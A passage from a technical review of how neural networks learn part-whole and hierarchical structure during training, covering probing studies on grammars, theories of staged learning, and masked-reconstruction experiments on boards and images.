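| Step 100,000 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |

By step 2,500, the probe's accuracy has risen almost 13 points for level 4 and has not changed for level 2. Accuracy is still higher for level 2, so a researcher without the baseline in the first row might conclude that the network learned the larger unit first. Level 2's high baseline may come from the grammar itself. In the example grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, three of the root's four rules begin with the same symbol, so a probe can infer a good deal about a token's level-2 ancestor from the token's position alone.

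By step 10,000, training had removed 100% of the untrained network's errors at level 6, 92% at level 5, 70% at level 4, 17% at level 3 and 5% at level 2, which shows a clear order. The untrained network was a variant whose attention uses the distance between tokens, so the comparison is slightly imperfect. The trained version of that variant learned faster but in the same order. By the same step, it had lost 94% of the errors at level 5, 88% at level 4, 69% at level 3 and 47% at level 2.

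Compounding errors, as in the earlier example of two parts that are each 90% decodable, do not fully explain the lag at the bottom of the tree. At step 2,500 the symbols on level 6 are 99.5% decodable, and a level-5 symbol has at most three of them as children. If errors were independent, all three would be correct about 98.5% of the time, yet accuracy on level 5 is only 84.2%. Higher in the tree, the children are decoded less accurately, so compounding errors could explain more of the delay.

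The levels also overlap in time. Level 4 gained another 11 points after step 10,000, while levels 3 and 2 were rising. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret this as "backward feature correction", in which training the deeper layers also improves the features that earlier layers compute. The curves fit that explanation but don't test it. They also don't show how much the timing varies between runs, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once.

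In a further experiment, a probe limited to the activation at a single position, or to that position and its immediate neighbours, still recovered an ancestor accurately at the last token of the ancestor's span, which is the first point at which a left-to-right network has processed the whole span. The network's attention fits this finding, since tokens at the end of one span attend to the ends of neighbouring spans more than their distance alone would predict. An algorithm that builds large spans from completed smaller ones would need such a link.

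This matters for any timeline of when wholes become decodable, because a probe on the first word of a phrase can miss a whole that the network encodes at the last word. The researchers made the restricted probe's task easier by testing it only where a span really ended. But other probes could decode whether a span ended at a given token.

The training task affects how far up the tree a network learns. DeBERTa, which reads in both directions and learns by filling in missing tokens, reached 99.6% on level 5 of the hardest grammar but only 77.5% on level 2, which is higher up the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the twenty or so surrounding tokens are usually enough to fill a gap. But with the 16-leaf sentences of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, a network learned the complete tree from the same kind of task.

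### Does the order depend on size or on usefulness?

The most recent checkpoint study, by Parley, suggests that the size of a unit isn't all that matters. In its grammar, each sentence has three rounds of branching, with eight possible symbols at each level. Every hidden symbol has two or three children with equal probability, which allows 1,872 tree shapes. The network predicts only the last token of a sentence. Parley tested it on 27-token sentences, in which every hidden symbol has three children. Only about one training sentence in 8,000 has that shape.

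Parley fitted linear probes for three hidden symbols at steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152. The symbol above tokens 22 to 24 became decodable first, then the one above tokens 19 to 21, and finally the one above tokens 1 to 9. The nine-token unit coming last fits the familiar order of parts before wholes. But the other two units also became decodable at different checkpoints, even though they are the same size and on the same level of the tree.

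The two groups differ in what they contribute to the prediction. If the network recognises tokens 22 to 24 as a complete group, it can infer that tokens 25 and 26 form a group of three with the missing token. Otherwise the missing token might form a pair with token 26. The group before that becomes useful only when the network starts to infer which larger unit the last groups belong to. The nine-token unit is both the largest of the three and the furthest from the missing token, so either its size or its distance could explain its late onset. Because the checkpoints are far apart, that onset could lie anywhere in the last 1.8 million steps.

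Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *Unraveling Syntax*. They divided grammars into subgrammars, each containing the rules for one kind of phrase, and tracked how far a small transformer's predictions were from the true probabilities within each. The error fell for all the subgrammars in parallel, and the network did not fully learn the simple ones before learning the grammar that contained them.

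This result is also about time, but it concerns prediction error, not what a probe can decode. Schulz and colleagues prove that the error on a whole grammar is the sum of the errors on its top-level subgrammars and on any fixed strings between them. The error on the whole therefore falls as the errors on its parts fall, even if the network has learned nothing about how phrases combine. Subgrammars learned "in parallel" can still be learned at different speeds, because the proof requires only that improving on one subgrammar does not make the others worse.

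Schulz and colleagues point out that earlier work which found distinct stages had trained networks on the final token alone, as Parley does. But Allen-Zhu and Li's networks predicted every token and still learned the levels in order, so training on the final token can't be the whole explanation. Schulz and colleagues also found that depth remained difficult for a network trained on nested parentheses. Its error stayed low when they lengthened the text at a constant depth, but grew when they nested the parentheses more deeply.

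### Order over layers

Garnier-Brun and colleagues probed each layer of their trained network separately. The probe had a hidden layer of 64 units, took one token's activation at a time as input, and was trained on 16,384 labelled sentences. It could decode a leaf's parent from the first layer, its grandparent from the second, and so on up the tree. At each layer, accuracy dropped for ancestors above the matching level.

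A nonlinear probe might work out some of the ancestors itself. To check this, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to networks trained on filtered data. When training sentences had no structure above blocks of four leaves, the probe could recover parents and grandparents accurately but not the higher ancestors. The probe was equally powerful in every case, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar order in their 12-layer networks, where ancestors near the root became decodable only in the deeper layers.

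Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* that such an arrangement is possible. For a certain class of grammars with *d* rounds of branching, there is a transformer with *d* blocks followed by 5*d* + 7 feedforward layers that almost never predicts a forbidden word. Each block identifies the hidden symbols one level higher than the block before it, and stores them where a linear probe could recover them. An earlier construction needed a number of layers proportional to the length of the sentence, which can grow exponentially with *d*.

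The proof is about order across layers in a network whose weights the researchers chose by hand, so it does not show whether training would find those weights, or in what order. It is also narrower in scope than the experiments. The number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes, and all the rules for a given symbol must have the same length, which excludes Parley's grammar and the example grammar of Allen-Zhu and Li.

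A trained network doesn't need one layer for each level of the tree. On the root task, Garnier-Brun and colleagues got comparable results with three layers and with four. In Parley's experiments, how layers corresponded to levels depended on the data. When all training sentences had the same tree shape, a three-layer network followed the tree closely, and a linear probe after layer *k* could predict the last token about as well as is possible from only the lowest *k* levels of rules. When the shapes varied, three-layer networks never reached the best possible predictions, even after about ten million steps. Networks with six and twelve layers did, and in both the nine-token unit was decodable from about the middle layer onwards. The tree had three levels in each case, so the first layer where the unit was decodable depended on the network's depth as well as the tree's.

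### Order in the amount of data

Few of these experiments can separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. The networks of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Parley saw new sentences at every step, so the longer they trained, the more examples they saw. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used fixed datasets, which makes the order of learning easier to interpret, and they also varied the size of the dataset.

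The number of examples a network needs does not simply follow the order in which it learns levels of structure during training. On the root task, fully filtered sentences needed unusually few examples, but partly filtered sentences needed notably more than sentences from the complete tree, even though they have fewer levels of structure. Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain that the complete tree determines the root, so a network can pick the right answer even if its probabilities are rough. Partial filtering leaves the root uncertain, so the best guess requires weighing the evidence precisely.

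The training target can matter even more. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) analyses the random hierarchy model, a family of trees with a fixed shape and random rules. Networks that learn by predicting tokens need exponentially more examples as the tree gets deeper. But an algorithm that groups symbols into larger units level by level can recover all the hidden symbols below the root from roughly *m*³ examples, where *m* is the number of rules per symbol, however deep the tree is. The same holds approximately for data2vec, a method that trains a network to predict the activations of a learned encoder instead of the tokens. Its targets become more abstract during training, so the network can still learn small units earlier in training than large ones, even though the large ones no longer require more data.

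## Why does learning come in stages?

Two mathematical theories explain why a network may learn one feature long before another, and they seem to predict opposite orders. In one, the network learns broad categories such as "animal" before narrow ones such as "bird". In the other, it must learn small units before it can recognise the larger ones they form. Both theories greatly simplify real networks to get exact formulas, so their predictions may not hold where their assumptions fail.

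### Broad distinctions first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network that multiplies its input by one weight matrix and the result by another, with no nonlinear function in between. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but a network with two matrices learns them differently.

The network is given an item's name and has to output the item's properties. In the smallest example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property. The two animals also share "can move", the two plants share "has roots", and each item has one property of its own, such as "can fly" for the canary.

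Saxe and colleagues compute the correlations between items and properties and split them with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a division of the items with the properties that follow that division, and its singular value *s* gives its strength. In this example, the first mode is what all four items share, and the other three separate animals from plants, canary from salmon, and oak from rose. Their strengths, in that order, are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1, or about 2.65 : 1.73 : 1 : 1. The animal-plant mode is stronger than the canary-salmon mode because it involves all four items and more of their properties.

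Let *a* be the strength with which the network currently expresses a mode. It is the product of a strength *c* in the first layer and a strength *d* in the second. Gradient descent changes each layer in proportion to the other layer's strength and the remaining error:

$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd).$$

Time *t* counts passes through the data, and the constant τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. If *c* and *d* start out equal, their product follows

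$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a).$$

Growth is slow at first because each layer passes so little signal to the other, and slow again at the end because little error remains. Integrating from a starting strength *a*₀ to half the final strength, *s*/2, gives the time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

With *a*₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at (τ/8) × ln 3,999, or about 1.04τ. A mode of strength 1 takes (τ/2) × ln 999, or about 3.45τ. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one is still below 1% of its final strength. Smaller initial weights make the stages more distinct because they delay each mode's rise without changing how long it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength, which is about 2.2τ/*s*.

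A network with a single weight matrix does not learn in such stages. Its modes follow τ *db*/*dt* = *s* − *b*, so each is half learned at about 0.69τ, regardless of its strength.

The stages can also make individual answers temporarily worse. When the network has learned the first two modes but not the one that separates the canary from the salmon, it gives both animals the same value for "can fly", halfway between no and yes. The salmon's value rises to this halfway point and then falls back to zero.

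Saxe and colleagues showed that in data where properties pass down a family tree with occasional mutations, broader distinctions have larger singular values, so the network learns them first. But if the categories at a lower level differ so much that the similarity between them is negative, the lower-level modes can become the strongest, and the network learns those first.

The formula describes how strongly a network expresses a distinction, not how well a probe can decode it. The simulation used 16 hidden units and only four items. Random weights would almost certainly give those items four linearly independent activations, so a linear probe could fit any labelling of them before the network was trained. The stages would appear in a probe's accuracy only if something such as noise in the activations or a penalty on large probe weights stopped the probe from using weak directions.

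The theory also assumes small initial weights and uncorrelated inputs, and Saxe and colleagues warn that a network that already has substantial knowledge can learn quite differently. Like a linear probe, a linear network cannot compute whether two parts match when they are encoded in separate slots.

### Small units first

The second theory concerns the random hierarchy model, a classification task introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023). The class label is the root of a tree. Each of the *n_c* classes can be written as any of *m* short strings of high-level features. Each of those features can be written as any of *m* strings of lower-level features, and so on for *L* rounds. No two symbols at the same level share a string.

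Different spellings of one symbol are *synonyms*. If A can be spelled PQ or RR, replacing PQ with RR never changes the class. A network that treats synonyms alike can replace each spelling with a single symbol, which shortens the input, and repeat this until it reaches the class.

Suppose that every spelling is a pair, the tree has three rounds, and there are eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight spellings per symbol. Each input then has eight tokens, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need roughly

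$$P^* \approx n_c\,m^L$$

training examples to bring their error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one possible input in 4,096. Networks with only two layers, which the researchers tested on smaller trees, needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

This number comes from the difficulty of finding synonyms when nobody labels them. A network can look at one position in the input and compare how often each pair occurs there in each class. Synonyms have identical frequencies, because the class affects the pair only through their shared parent. Other pairs usually differ. With *v* symbols per level, the relative size of those differences is about

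$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

A training set of *P* examples contains each combination of class and pair about *P*/(*n_c mv*) times, so chance variation in the counts is about

$$\text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c\,m\,v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The signal and noise are equal when *P* reaches the number above. In the example, the signal is 1/√8, or about 35%. With 512 training examples, each combination occurs about once and the noise is about 100%. With 4,096 examples, each combination occurs about eight times and the noise falls to 35%.

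To test this explanation, the researchers changed the rules so that each pair, at every level, was equally common in all classes. The resulting trees generalise the two-slot sameness problem. Deep networks did little better than guessing on them, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The failure was clearest when there were more than two symbols per level.

With class labels, however, the theory predicts that the lowest level needs the most data, because every round of rules between a pair and the class weakens the correlation between them. A training set large enough to reveal the lowest synonyms is therefore also large enough for the levels above. Consistent with this, Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks became insensitive to synonyms at every level at the same training-set size. Small units come first only in that the network has to compute them in earlier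 layers.

### Why predicting tokens produces separate steps

A missing token correlates most strongly with the tokens that share its parent, and the correlation weakens with each step further away in the tree. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, showed that a limited training set is enough to detect correlations only up to a certain distance. With more data, the network can use correlations over longer distances to work out symbols higher in the tree. According to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, each rule between a unit and the training target that the network has not yet worked out multiplies the number of examples it needs by *m*. The symbols furthest from the target are the lowest ones when the network trains on class labels and the highest ones when it predicts tokens.

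The number of examples needed to learn each level also depends on the network's design. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) finds that each further level multiplies that number by about *m*² for transformers and about *m* for convolutional networks. For *m* = 6, those factors are 36 and 6. Convolutional networks use the same filters at every position, so what they learn about synonyms in one place carries over to the others. Networks with equally local filters but no such sharing improved as fast as the convolutional ones for two steps, then slowed down like the transformers.

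The same work tracked a transformer's activations during training on four-level trees. The network's error on the missing token fell in distinct steps. At the first step, the last-layer activation depended mainly on the token just before the gap. At later steps, it became sensitive to changes in hidden symbols higher and higher in the tree. After each step, changing the tokens below the newly learned symbol while keeping the symbol the same had little effect, which suggests that the activation encoded the symbol rather than those tokens. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent delayed the steps by a constant factor.

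### Parts that move, and gradient descent

Parts also shift position in photographs. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added blanks to the random hierarchy model, so that each informative symbol can sit anywhere in a small block with *k* empty places. This multiplies the amount of training data a convolutional network needs by about (*k* + 1)², however many levels the tree has. Without shared filters, the factor is (*k* + 1) to the power *L*, where *L* is the number of levels. With one blank and three levels, the factors are 4 and 8. The networks learned to ignore shifts and synonyms at the same training-set size, so moving a part acts much like replacing it with a synonym.

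All these estimates assume that a network picks up a correlation as soon as there is enough data to detect it. Cagnetta and colleagues could derive this only for one step of gradient descent in a two-layer network that reads one patch of the input. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole task from about *m* to the power *L* examples. Unlike ordinary training, their method trains the layers one at a time, and it uses a network designed to match the branching of the tree. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) extends this kind of theory to parsing. It also analyses a proposed algorithm, and it describes the mathematics of gradient descent in deep networks as beyond the current state of the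 field.

### Kinds and parts

The two theories are compatible because the first concerns a taxonomy and the second part-whole structure. Saxe and colleagues' linear network receives the canary as a single input, so their theory doesn't cover how a network would assemble a canary from a beak and wings. A network could therefore learn broad categories before narrow ones and still need to recognise edges before it can recognise either.

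In both theories the network first learns the strongest correlation with its training target that it can detect, and detecting one requires enough data. Saxe and colleagues derive a threshold for categories hidden among random properties, below which the network doesn't learn the category at all. In a set of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties is large enough to learn when its signal-to-noise ratio is 1, since 40 × 40 is 1,600, which is more than √(1,000 × 1,600), or about 1,265.

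The network must also be able to compute the feature from what it has already learned. In the random hierarchy model, high-level symbols correlate more strongly with the class than any pair of tokens does, but the network cannot use them until it has grouped the lower-level synonyms. The linear network can learn a broad category without such an earlier step because its input already identifies the item.

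Physical size itself plays no role in either theory, so a whole can become decodable before its parts. Suppose a network must report many properties of vehicles. Whether the vehicle is a car affects many of them, which gives that distinction a strength of 4, while the presence of a hubcap affects few and has a strength of 1. By the growth equation, the network has half learned "car" by 1.04τ and "hubcap" by 3.45τ.

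A network can also predict a whole from surface evidence before it has learned the units in between, as the transformers did when they predicted the root of a filtered tree. This should be easiest when the whole has few surface forms. If a car always appeared in the same view and colour, the network could identify it with a coarse template, and training would do little to teach the network what wheels look like in general. But the network can't take this shortcut if no single part gives evidence about the whole, as in the trees without correlations.

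### Combinations that never appear in training

Both theories concern outputs that the network is trained to produce. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) examines when a network can combine relations into facts it was not trained on. In the model, each entity *a* has a position **x**ₐ and each relation *r* has a displacement **r**. Learning that *a* stands in relation *r* to *b* means making **x**ₐ + **r** equal to the position of *b*.

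In these artificial worlds, following relation *x* and then relation *y* always leads to the same entity as following relation *z* once. Training includes only some of the *z* facts, and the rest are test questions. The network has to learn the law **r**_z = **r**_x + **r**_y, and its answer is correct if the right entity is nearest to the predicted position.

Rydel writes each training fact as a row of a matrix and again splits the problem into modes. Each mode is a combination of positions and displacements, and its eigenvalue λ measures how firmly the training facts constrain that combination. In the simplest version of the model, the error in each mode shrinks in proportion to

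$$e^{-\lambda t/\tau}.$$

A law therefore becomes available late if it depends on modes with small eigenvalues. If it depends on a mode with an eigenvalue of zero, the facts do not determine the law, and further training on the same facts cannot change that.

Rydel tested this in three experiments. Each used 200 random worlds and stored the positions and displacements as one matrix or as a product of two or three matrices. In the first experiment, networks learned 16 laws backed by different amounts of evidence. In the second, the *z* facts did not connect to any *x*-then-*y* path, so the law was undetermined until Rydel added one linking fact. In the third, two separate sets of entities had the same relations, and Rydel then joined the sets by adding one fact.

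| Result | One matrix | Two matrices | Three matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median epochs to learn a law, from the fastest law to the slowest | 4,000–21,438 | 1,025–2,062 | 1,125–1,400 |
| Withheld facts retrieved 2,000 epochs later, with and without the linking fact | 77.4% and 10.9% | 100% and 3.2% | 100% and 2.6% |
| Correct comparisons between the two sets (out of 80) 30,000 epochs later, with and without the joining fact | 77.8 and 0.7 | 79.9 and 0.0 | 80.0 and 0.0 |

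The spread of learning times in the first row narrows with depth, from about 5.4-fold to 1.2-fold, whereas in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, depth creates the spread. This is partly because Saxe and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs, which make a single matrix learn every mode at the same rate. Rydel's facts constrain some combinations more firmly than others, so even a single matrix learns them at different speeds.

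Joining the two sets also disrupted what the network had already learned. In 468 of the 600 runs with the joining fact, the network began getting at least one of its original facts wrong, though all but one of those runs recovered. A learning curve can therefore dip while the network improves elsewhere.

Rydel's predictions of when each ability would appear had median errors of at most 10 epochs. For two and three matrices, the predictions come from numerically solving the network's own training equations from the same initial weights, which makes the close agreement less surprising. All the networks were linear and all the laws were additive. In probing, a combination may be missing because the network is still learning it or because the training data never determine it, and a flat probe curve would look the same in both cases.

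### From artificial trees to real data

Cagnetta and Wyart tested part of their theory on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. In the Shakespeare text, the correlation between two characters falls roughly as their distance to the power −1.4, while sampling noise falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data. The data needed to detect a correlation should then grow as the distance to the power 2.8, so doubling the distance takes about seven times as much data. Small transformers that could see only a limited number of preceding characters stopped improving at about the predicted amounts of data. This supports the link between the amount of data and the distance over which correlations can be detected, but it does not show that the networks formed words or phrases along the way.

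The evidence is weaker for images. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 spellings per feature, they estimated that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. However, nobody has measured the number of levels or spellings in photographs, and the true number of examples could easily fall within such a wide range even if the formula were wrong.

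Real data also violate the model's assumption that all spellings are equally common. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) lets some rules occur much more often than others. This changes how classification performance improves with data, but the long-run rate of improvement in next-token prediction still depends only on the tree. For individual units, though, frequency should matter in both tasks, as it does for words in language models. A common phrase may provide a detectable signal before a rare word does. Natural language also has ambiguous strings and trees of many shapes, so the steps for different units may occur at different times, and their average can look like one smooth curve.

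## What makes a network represent a whole and not just its parts?

In the theories above, a network learns a unit because the unit helps it predict something. If the parts alone are enough for every prediction, encoding the whole would not lower the training error, and the network may never encode it. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, tested a version of this idea on small transformers that filled in missing squares on a board.

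### Boards, objects and composites

Each board is an 8 × 8 or 10 × 10 grid with one token per square. The vocabulary has ten background tokens, ten object tokens and an "unknown" token that marks a masked square. Before training, the researchers made ten *root objects* by filling 3 × 3 grids with randomly chosen object tokens. They then arranged root objects in 2 × 2 blocks to make five *composites*, each covering 36 squares.

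A token typically occurs in about six of the ten root objects, so one token rarely identifies its root object. The five composites have 20 places for root objects, so a root object fills two on average and may not identify its composite either.

A program makes each training board by covering the grid with one background token, placing one or more objects at random and masking some squares. The network has to restore the original board. It has three blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between squares, and a small feedforward network, which processes every square separately. An activation has 64 entries per square. The network supplies a separate position code to every attention layer and feedforward network, whereas most transformers mix position information into the activation at the start. In a preliminary comparison of designs, this design fully restored all new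 boards with one root object and 91% of those with two (medians over at least three runs).

Ferry and colleagues fitted linear probes at 12 points in the network, four per block. Each probe received the activation of a single square.

### Scattered masks and missing objects

Some networks trained only with scattered masks, which hid individual squares at random. Others also trained with patches that hid one entire root object of a composite. The researchers then gave all networks the same kinds of boards, each showing one composite. Half the boards had a single masked square, and the other half had a fully masked root object.

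Networks trained with scattered masks alone did not develop linearly separable representations of composites, and they could not use the rest of a composite to restore a missing root object. Probes decoded the composite more accurately with patch masks, and the signal was clearest at the masked squares of a missing root object.

Scattered masks give a network little need to represent the composite. Suppose each square has a 25% chance of being masked. All nine squares of a root object are then masked in 1 of 4⁹ (262,144) cases, and at most one stays visible in about 1 in 9,400. Two visible squares are usually enough to identify the root object, because any other root object has a 1/10 chance of matching a given square and a 1/100 chance of matching both.

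Let *X* be a missing token at a known place, *N* the visible tokens of the same root object, and *C* the composite. The composite's additional information about the missing token is

$$I(X; C \mid N) = H(X \mid N) - H(X \mid N, C).$$

If *N* identifies the root object, both terms on the right are zero, and knowing the composite adds no information about the token. If the whole root object is missing, *N* is empty, and the first term can be as large as log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The second term is still zero because the composite and the place within it determine the token.

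The same reasoning explains why scattered masks are enough for the network to learn root objects, which are also wholes made of tokens. The network needs the root object to restore even one missing token. Ferry and colleagues report that root objects also became decodable in networks trained on boards without composites, though they don't show the data.

A network tends to learn a whole when the nearby visible pieces are not enough to determine the answer. The patch-trained networks still infer the missing root object from parts, but the parts they use are the other three root objects.

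These results also depend on where the probe is placed. Even in patch-trained networks, probes at visible squares decoded composites poorly. In the networks with scattered masks, a probe that combined several squares might well have recovered the composite from the root objects it could identify there. The experiment shows that those networks did not bring this information together at any one square.

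### From root objects to composites

At visible squares, a linear probe identifies the root object almost perfectly from the first attention layer onwards. Ferry and colleagues also made two versions of each root object. A probe fitted to only one version identified the other perfectly in the second and third attention layers.

The network also encodes a token's place within its root object, largely separately from the object's identity. Probes for the root object, each fitted without data from one place, still identified the object perfectly at that place. Probes for the place, each fitted without data from one root object, were more than 80% accurate on that object.

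On boards with a missing root object, composites become decodable at the masked squares from the second attention layer onwards, one layer after root objects become decodable at the visible squares. The network might be building composites out of root objects, or it might be computing them directly from tokens and taking one layer longer to do so.

To decide between these possibilities, Ferry and colleagues edited the activations of visible squares just before the second attention layer. They first fitted a linear classifier that distinguishes root objects and used its weights to define a direction *w* of length 1. They then replaced the component of an activation *z* along that direction with the component of an activation *z*\* from a different root object:

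$$z' = z + (w\cdot z^* - w\cdot z)\,w.$$

The edit changes only the component along *w*. According to the probes, it disrupted the root object's identity but left the token's intact. After the second attention layer, a probe could no longer decode the composite reliably. This suggests that computing the composite requires information about root objects. If the network had computed the composite directly from tokens, the edit should have made little difference.

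A second experiment tested whether root objects are sufficient. Ferry and colleagues replaced the activation at every visible object square with the average activation for its root object, which removes the token's identity and its place in the object. The network still had each square's position on the board, because the position code enters every layer separately. The composite remained decodable. When they used averages from the wrong root objects, the network no longer formed the correct composite. Both experiments gave consistent results in the four runs shown.

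The reverse step, from the composite to the missing root object, has weaker support. The researchers edited either the composite or the root object at the masked squares in the second attention layer, then measured how well a probe could decode the root object later in the network. In two of four runs, editing the composite impaired decoding more than editing the root object did, and in the other two the effects were similar. Edits in random directions had little effect. But edits aimed at the composite also tended to disturb the root object, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

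### Composite information that the network no longer uses

Ferry and colleagues also replaced one composite with another. Suppose composite A consists of root objects *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and composite B consists of *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. The board is missing *a*. If the network uses the composite, replacing the information about A with the average for B should make the network fill in *e*.

Editing the composite in the second attention layer changed the output as intended. Probes could also decode the composite later in the network, but edits there had little or no effect on the output. Presumably, the network had already computed what to put in the missing squares by then and no longer used the composite.

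Some of these edits may instead have failed because the network repaired them. In a related experiment on root objects, editing a single square in an early layer had less effect than editing all the object's squares, because later attention layers could restore the original from the unedited squares. The composite edits covered every square of the missing root object, but the third attention layer could still have rebuilt the composite from the visible root objects. After that layer, squares no longer exchange information, so the network cannot repair edits made there in this way.

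### How far the evidence goes

Ferry and colleagues call their experiments on part-whole structure "qualitative case studies". The experiments covered only a few runs of a three-block network, on boards with five composites, and the paper reports some supporting results without data.

The network's representation of a composite may also be little more than a list of its root objects. An attention layer computes weighted averages of information from other squares. At a masked square, it could average the identities of the three visible root objects, and a linear probe could then detect the composite from that average, much as it detected "both slots hold P" in the two-slot example. Replacing composite A with composite B does not rule this out, because the average activation for B would also contain B's root objects. A stronger test would use composites that no single root object gives evidence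 for, though deep networks did little better than guessing on trees with that property.

A network trained with scattered masks almost never sees a fully masked root object before the test, so some of its failure could also come from unfamiliar input. Because patch masks both make the composite useful and familiarize the network with boards like those in the test, comparing the two kinds of masking doesn't separate these effects.

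### Changing the mask in photographs

No one seems to have directly replicated the masked-board experiment, but Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) present a theory that fits its result in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*. A masked autoencoder reconstructs the masked patches of an image from the visible ones. Kong and colleagues treat the image as the product of a hierarchy of hidden variables. For every mask, they find the smallest set of these variables that accounts for what the visible and masked pixels have in common. They prove that the encoder recovers this set if several functions in the model are invertible.

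On the boards, if a mask covers part of a root object, the root object links the visible squares to the hidden ones. If the mask covers the whole root object, only the composite still links them.

The theory also predicts that too much masking is harmful, because a few visible patches may cover only a fragment of a large unit. To test this, Kong and colleagues trained image transformers with different masking ratios and fitted linear probes for the category of the main object. Accuracy rose from 47.5% with 10% masking to 67.4% with 75%, then fell to 63.0% with 90%. Increasing the width of the masks from 8 to 16 pixels also raised accuracy, from 62.6% to 69.0%. For 32-pixel masks, the paper's table gives 73.3%, but its text describes a significant drop. None of the probes targeted parts, so these results concern only how accessible the object category was.

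*Context Matters* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later parallel to the board experiment. It compared masking random patches with masking whole objects. In a small artificial test, images contained some of five shapes, and a yellow circle always appeared with a blue triangle. The researchers hid one of the pair and left the other visible. A network trained with object masks restored the missing shape 93.25% of the time, while one trained with random patch masks never did and filled the gap with background.

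Zhong and colleagues trained an image network on photographs with whole objects masked, then connected it to a language model. The object masks raised accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, from 37.0% to 40.0%. Their method also changed the training loss to give small objects more weight, so the masks might not explain the whole gain. They measured reconstructions and answers but did not probe the network for representations of wholes, and a reconstruction test that hides an entire object again favours the network trained on such gaps. The result fits later evidence that image networks trained on masked patches only weakly encode which patches belong to the same object.

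### Changing the prediction target

Scattered masks do not always prevent a network from learning larger units. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, networks filled in a random 15% of the tokens in sentences from the random hierarchy model, and they did learn the higher levels. The data they needed for a symbol ℓ levels above the tokens grew in proportion to

$$v\,m^{\ell+2},$$

where *v* is the number of symbols per level and *m* the number of spellings per symbol. With 16 symbols and four spellings, the requirements for the first three levels are in the ratio 1,024 : 4,096 : 16,384.

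In these sentences, nearby tokens leave the answer uncertain. If every spelling is a pair, there are *vm* permitted pairs, so a visible token has *m* possible partners on average, or four in this example. Symbols higher in the tree help the network choose among them. On Ferry and colleagues' boards, a few visible squares usually leave only one possibility. The amount of uncertainty a mask leaves therefore matters more than whether the mask is scattered.

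Data2vec masks the same share of tokens, but the amount of data it needs does not grow with the depth of the tree. The comparison with token prediction used the same kind of data and networks with matching numbers of parameters, so it gives cleaner evidence than the boards that the objective affects how easily a network learns a whole. However, it shows only that the two objectives need different amounts of data, not that a network trained to predict tokens can't learn the whole.

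DeBERTa, which Allen-Zhu and Li trained to predict masked tokens, also differs from networks that predict the next token. On the hardest grammar, DeBERTa reached 77.5% on the larger units of level 2, while a GPT-2 variant that also uses relative distances in its attention reached 93.5%. On the smaller units of level 4, DeBERTa was slightly ahead, with 96.3% against 94.8%. Both networks exceeded 99% at level 2 in five of the seven grammars, so the training objective seems to matter most when the tree is hard to infer. But the networks also differ in architecture, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

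Networks trained on different objectives also behave differently. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared several objectives on five tasks in which a network could rely on word order or sentence structure. For example, to turn "the girl who can sing will dance" into a question, a speaker moves "will", the auxiliary of the main clause, even though "can" comes first. Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on sentences like those in training, but only language modelling consistently led to high accuracy on new sentences that required the structural rule. This result did not come from probes, so it shows which rule the networks followed but not how they encoded phrases.

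The training data matter as well as the objective. *Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions* held the task of modelling sequences fixed and varied how much large-scale structure the sequences contained. The networks' internal representations changed systematically with the amount of structure. A whole can help with prediction only if the data contain a regularity that involves it.

### From layers to checkpoints

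Ferry and colleagues tracked reconstruction accuracy at each epoch, but they fitted their probes only to trained networks. Their finding that root objects come before composites therefore applies to the order of layers, not the order of learning. The finished network needs root objects to compute composites, so it may well have learned root objects first. But it could have learned a direct route from tokens to composites early in training and replaced it later. Fitting one probe for root objects at visible squares and another for composites at masked squares, at each saved checkpoint, would show which became decodable first. Repeating the necessity edit at each checkpoint would show when the network began to build composites from root objects.

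## When do parts and objects appear in image networks?

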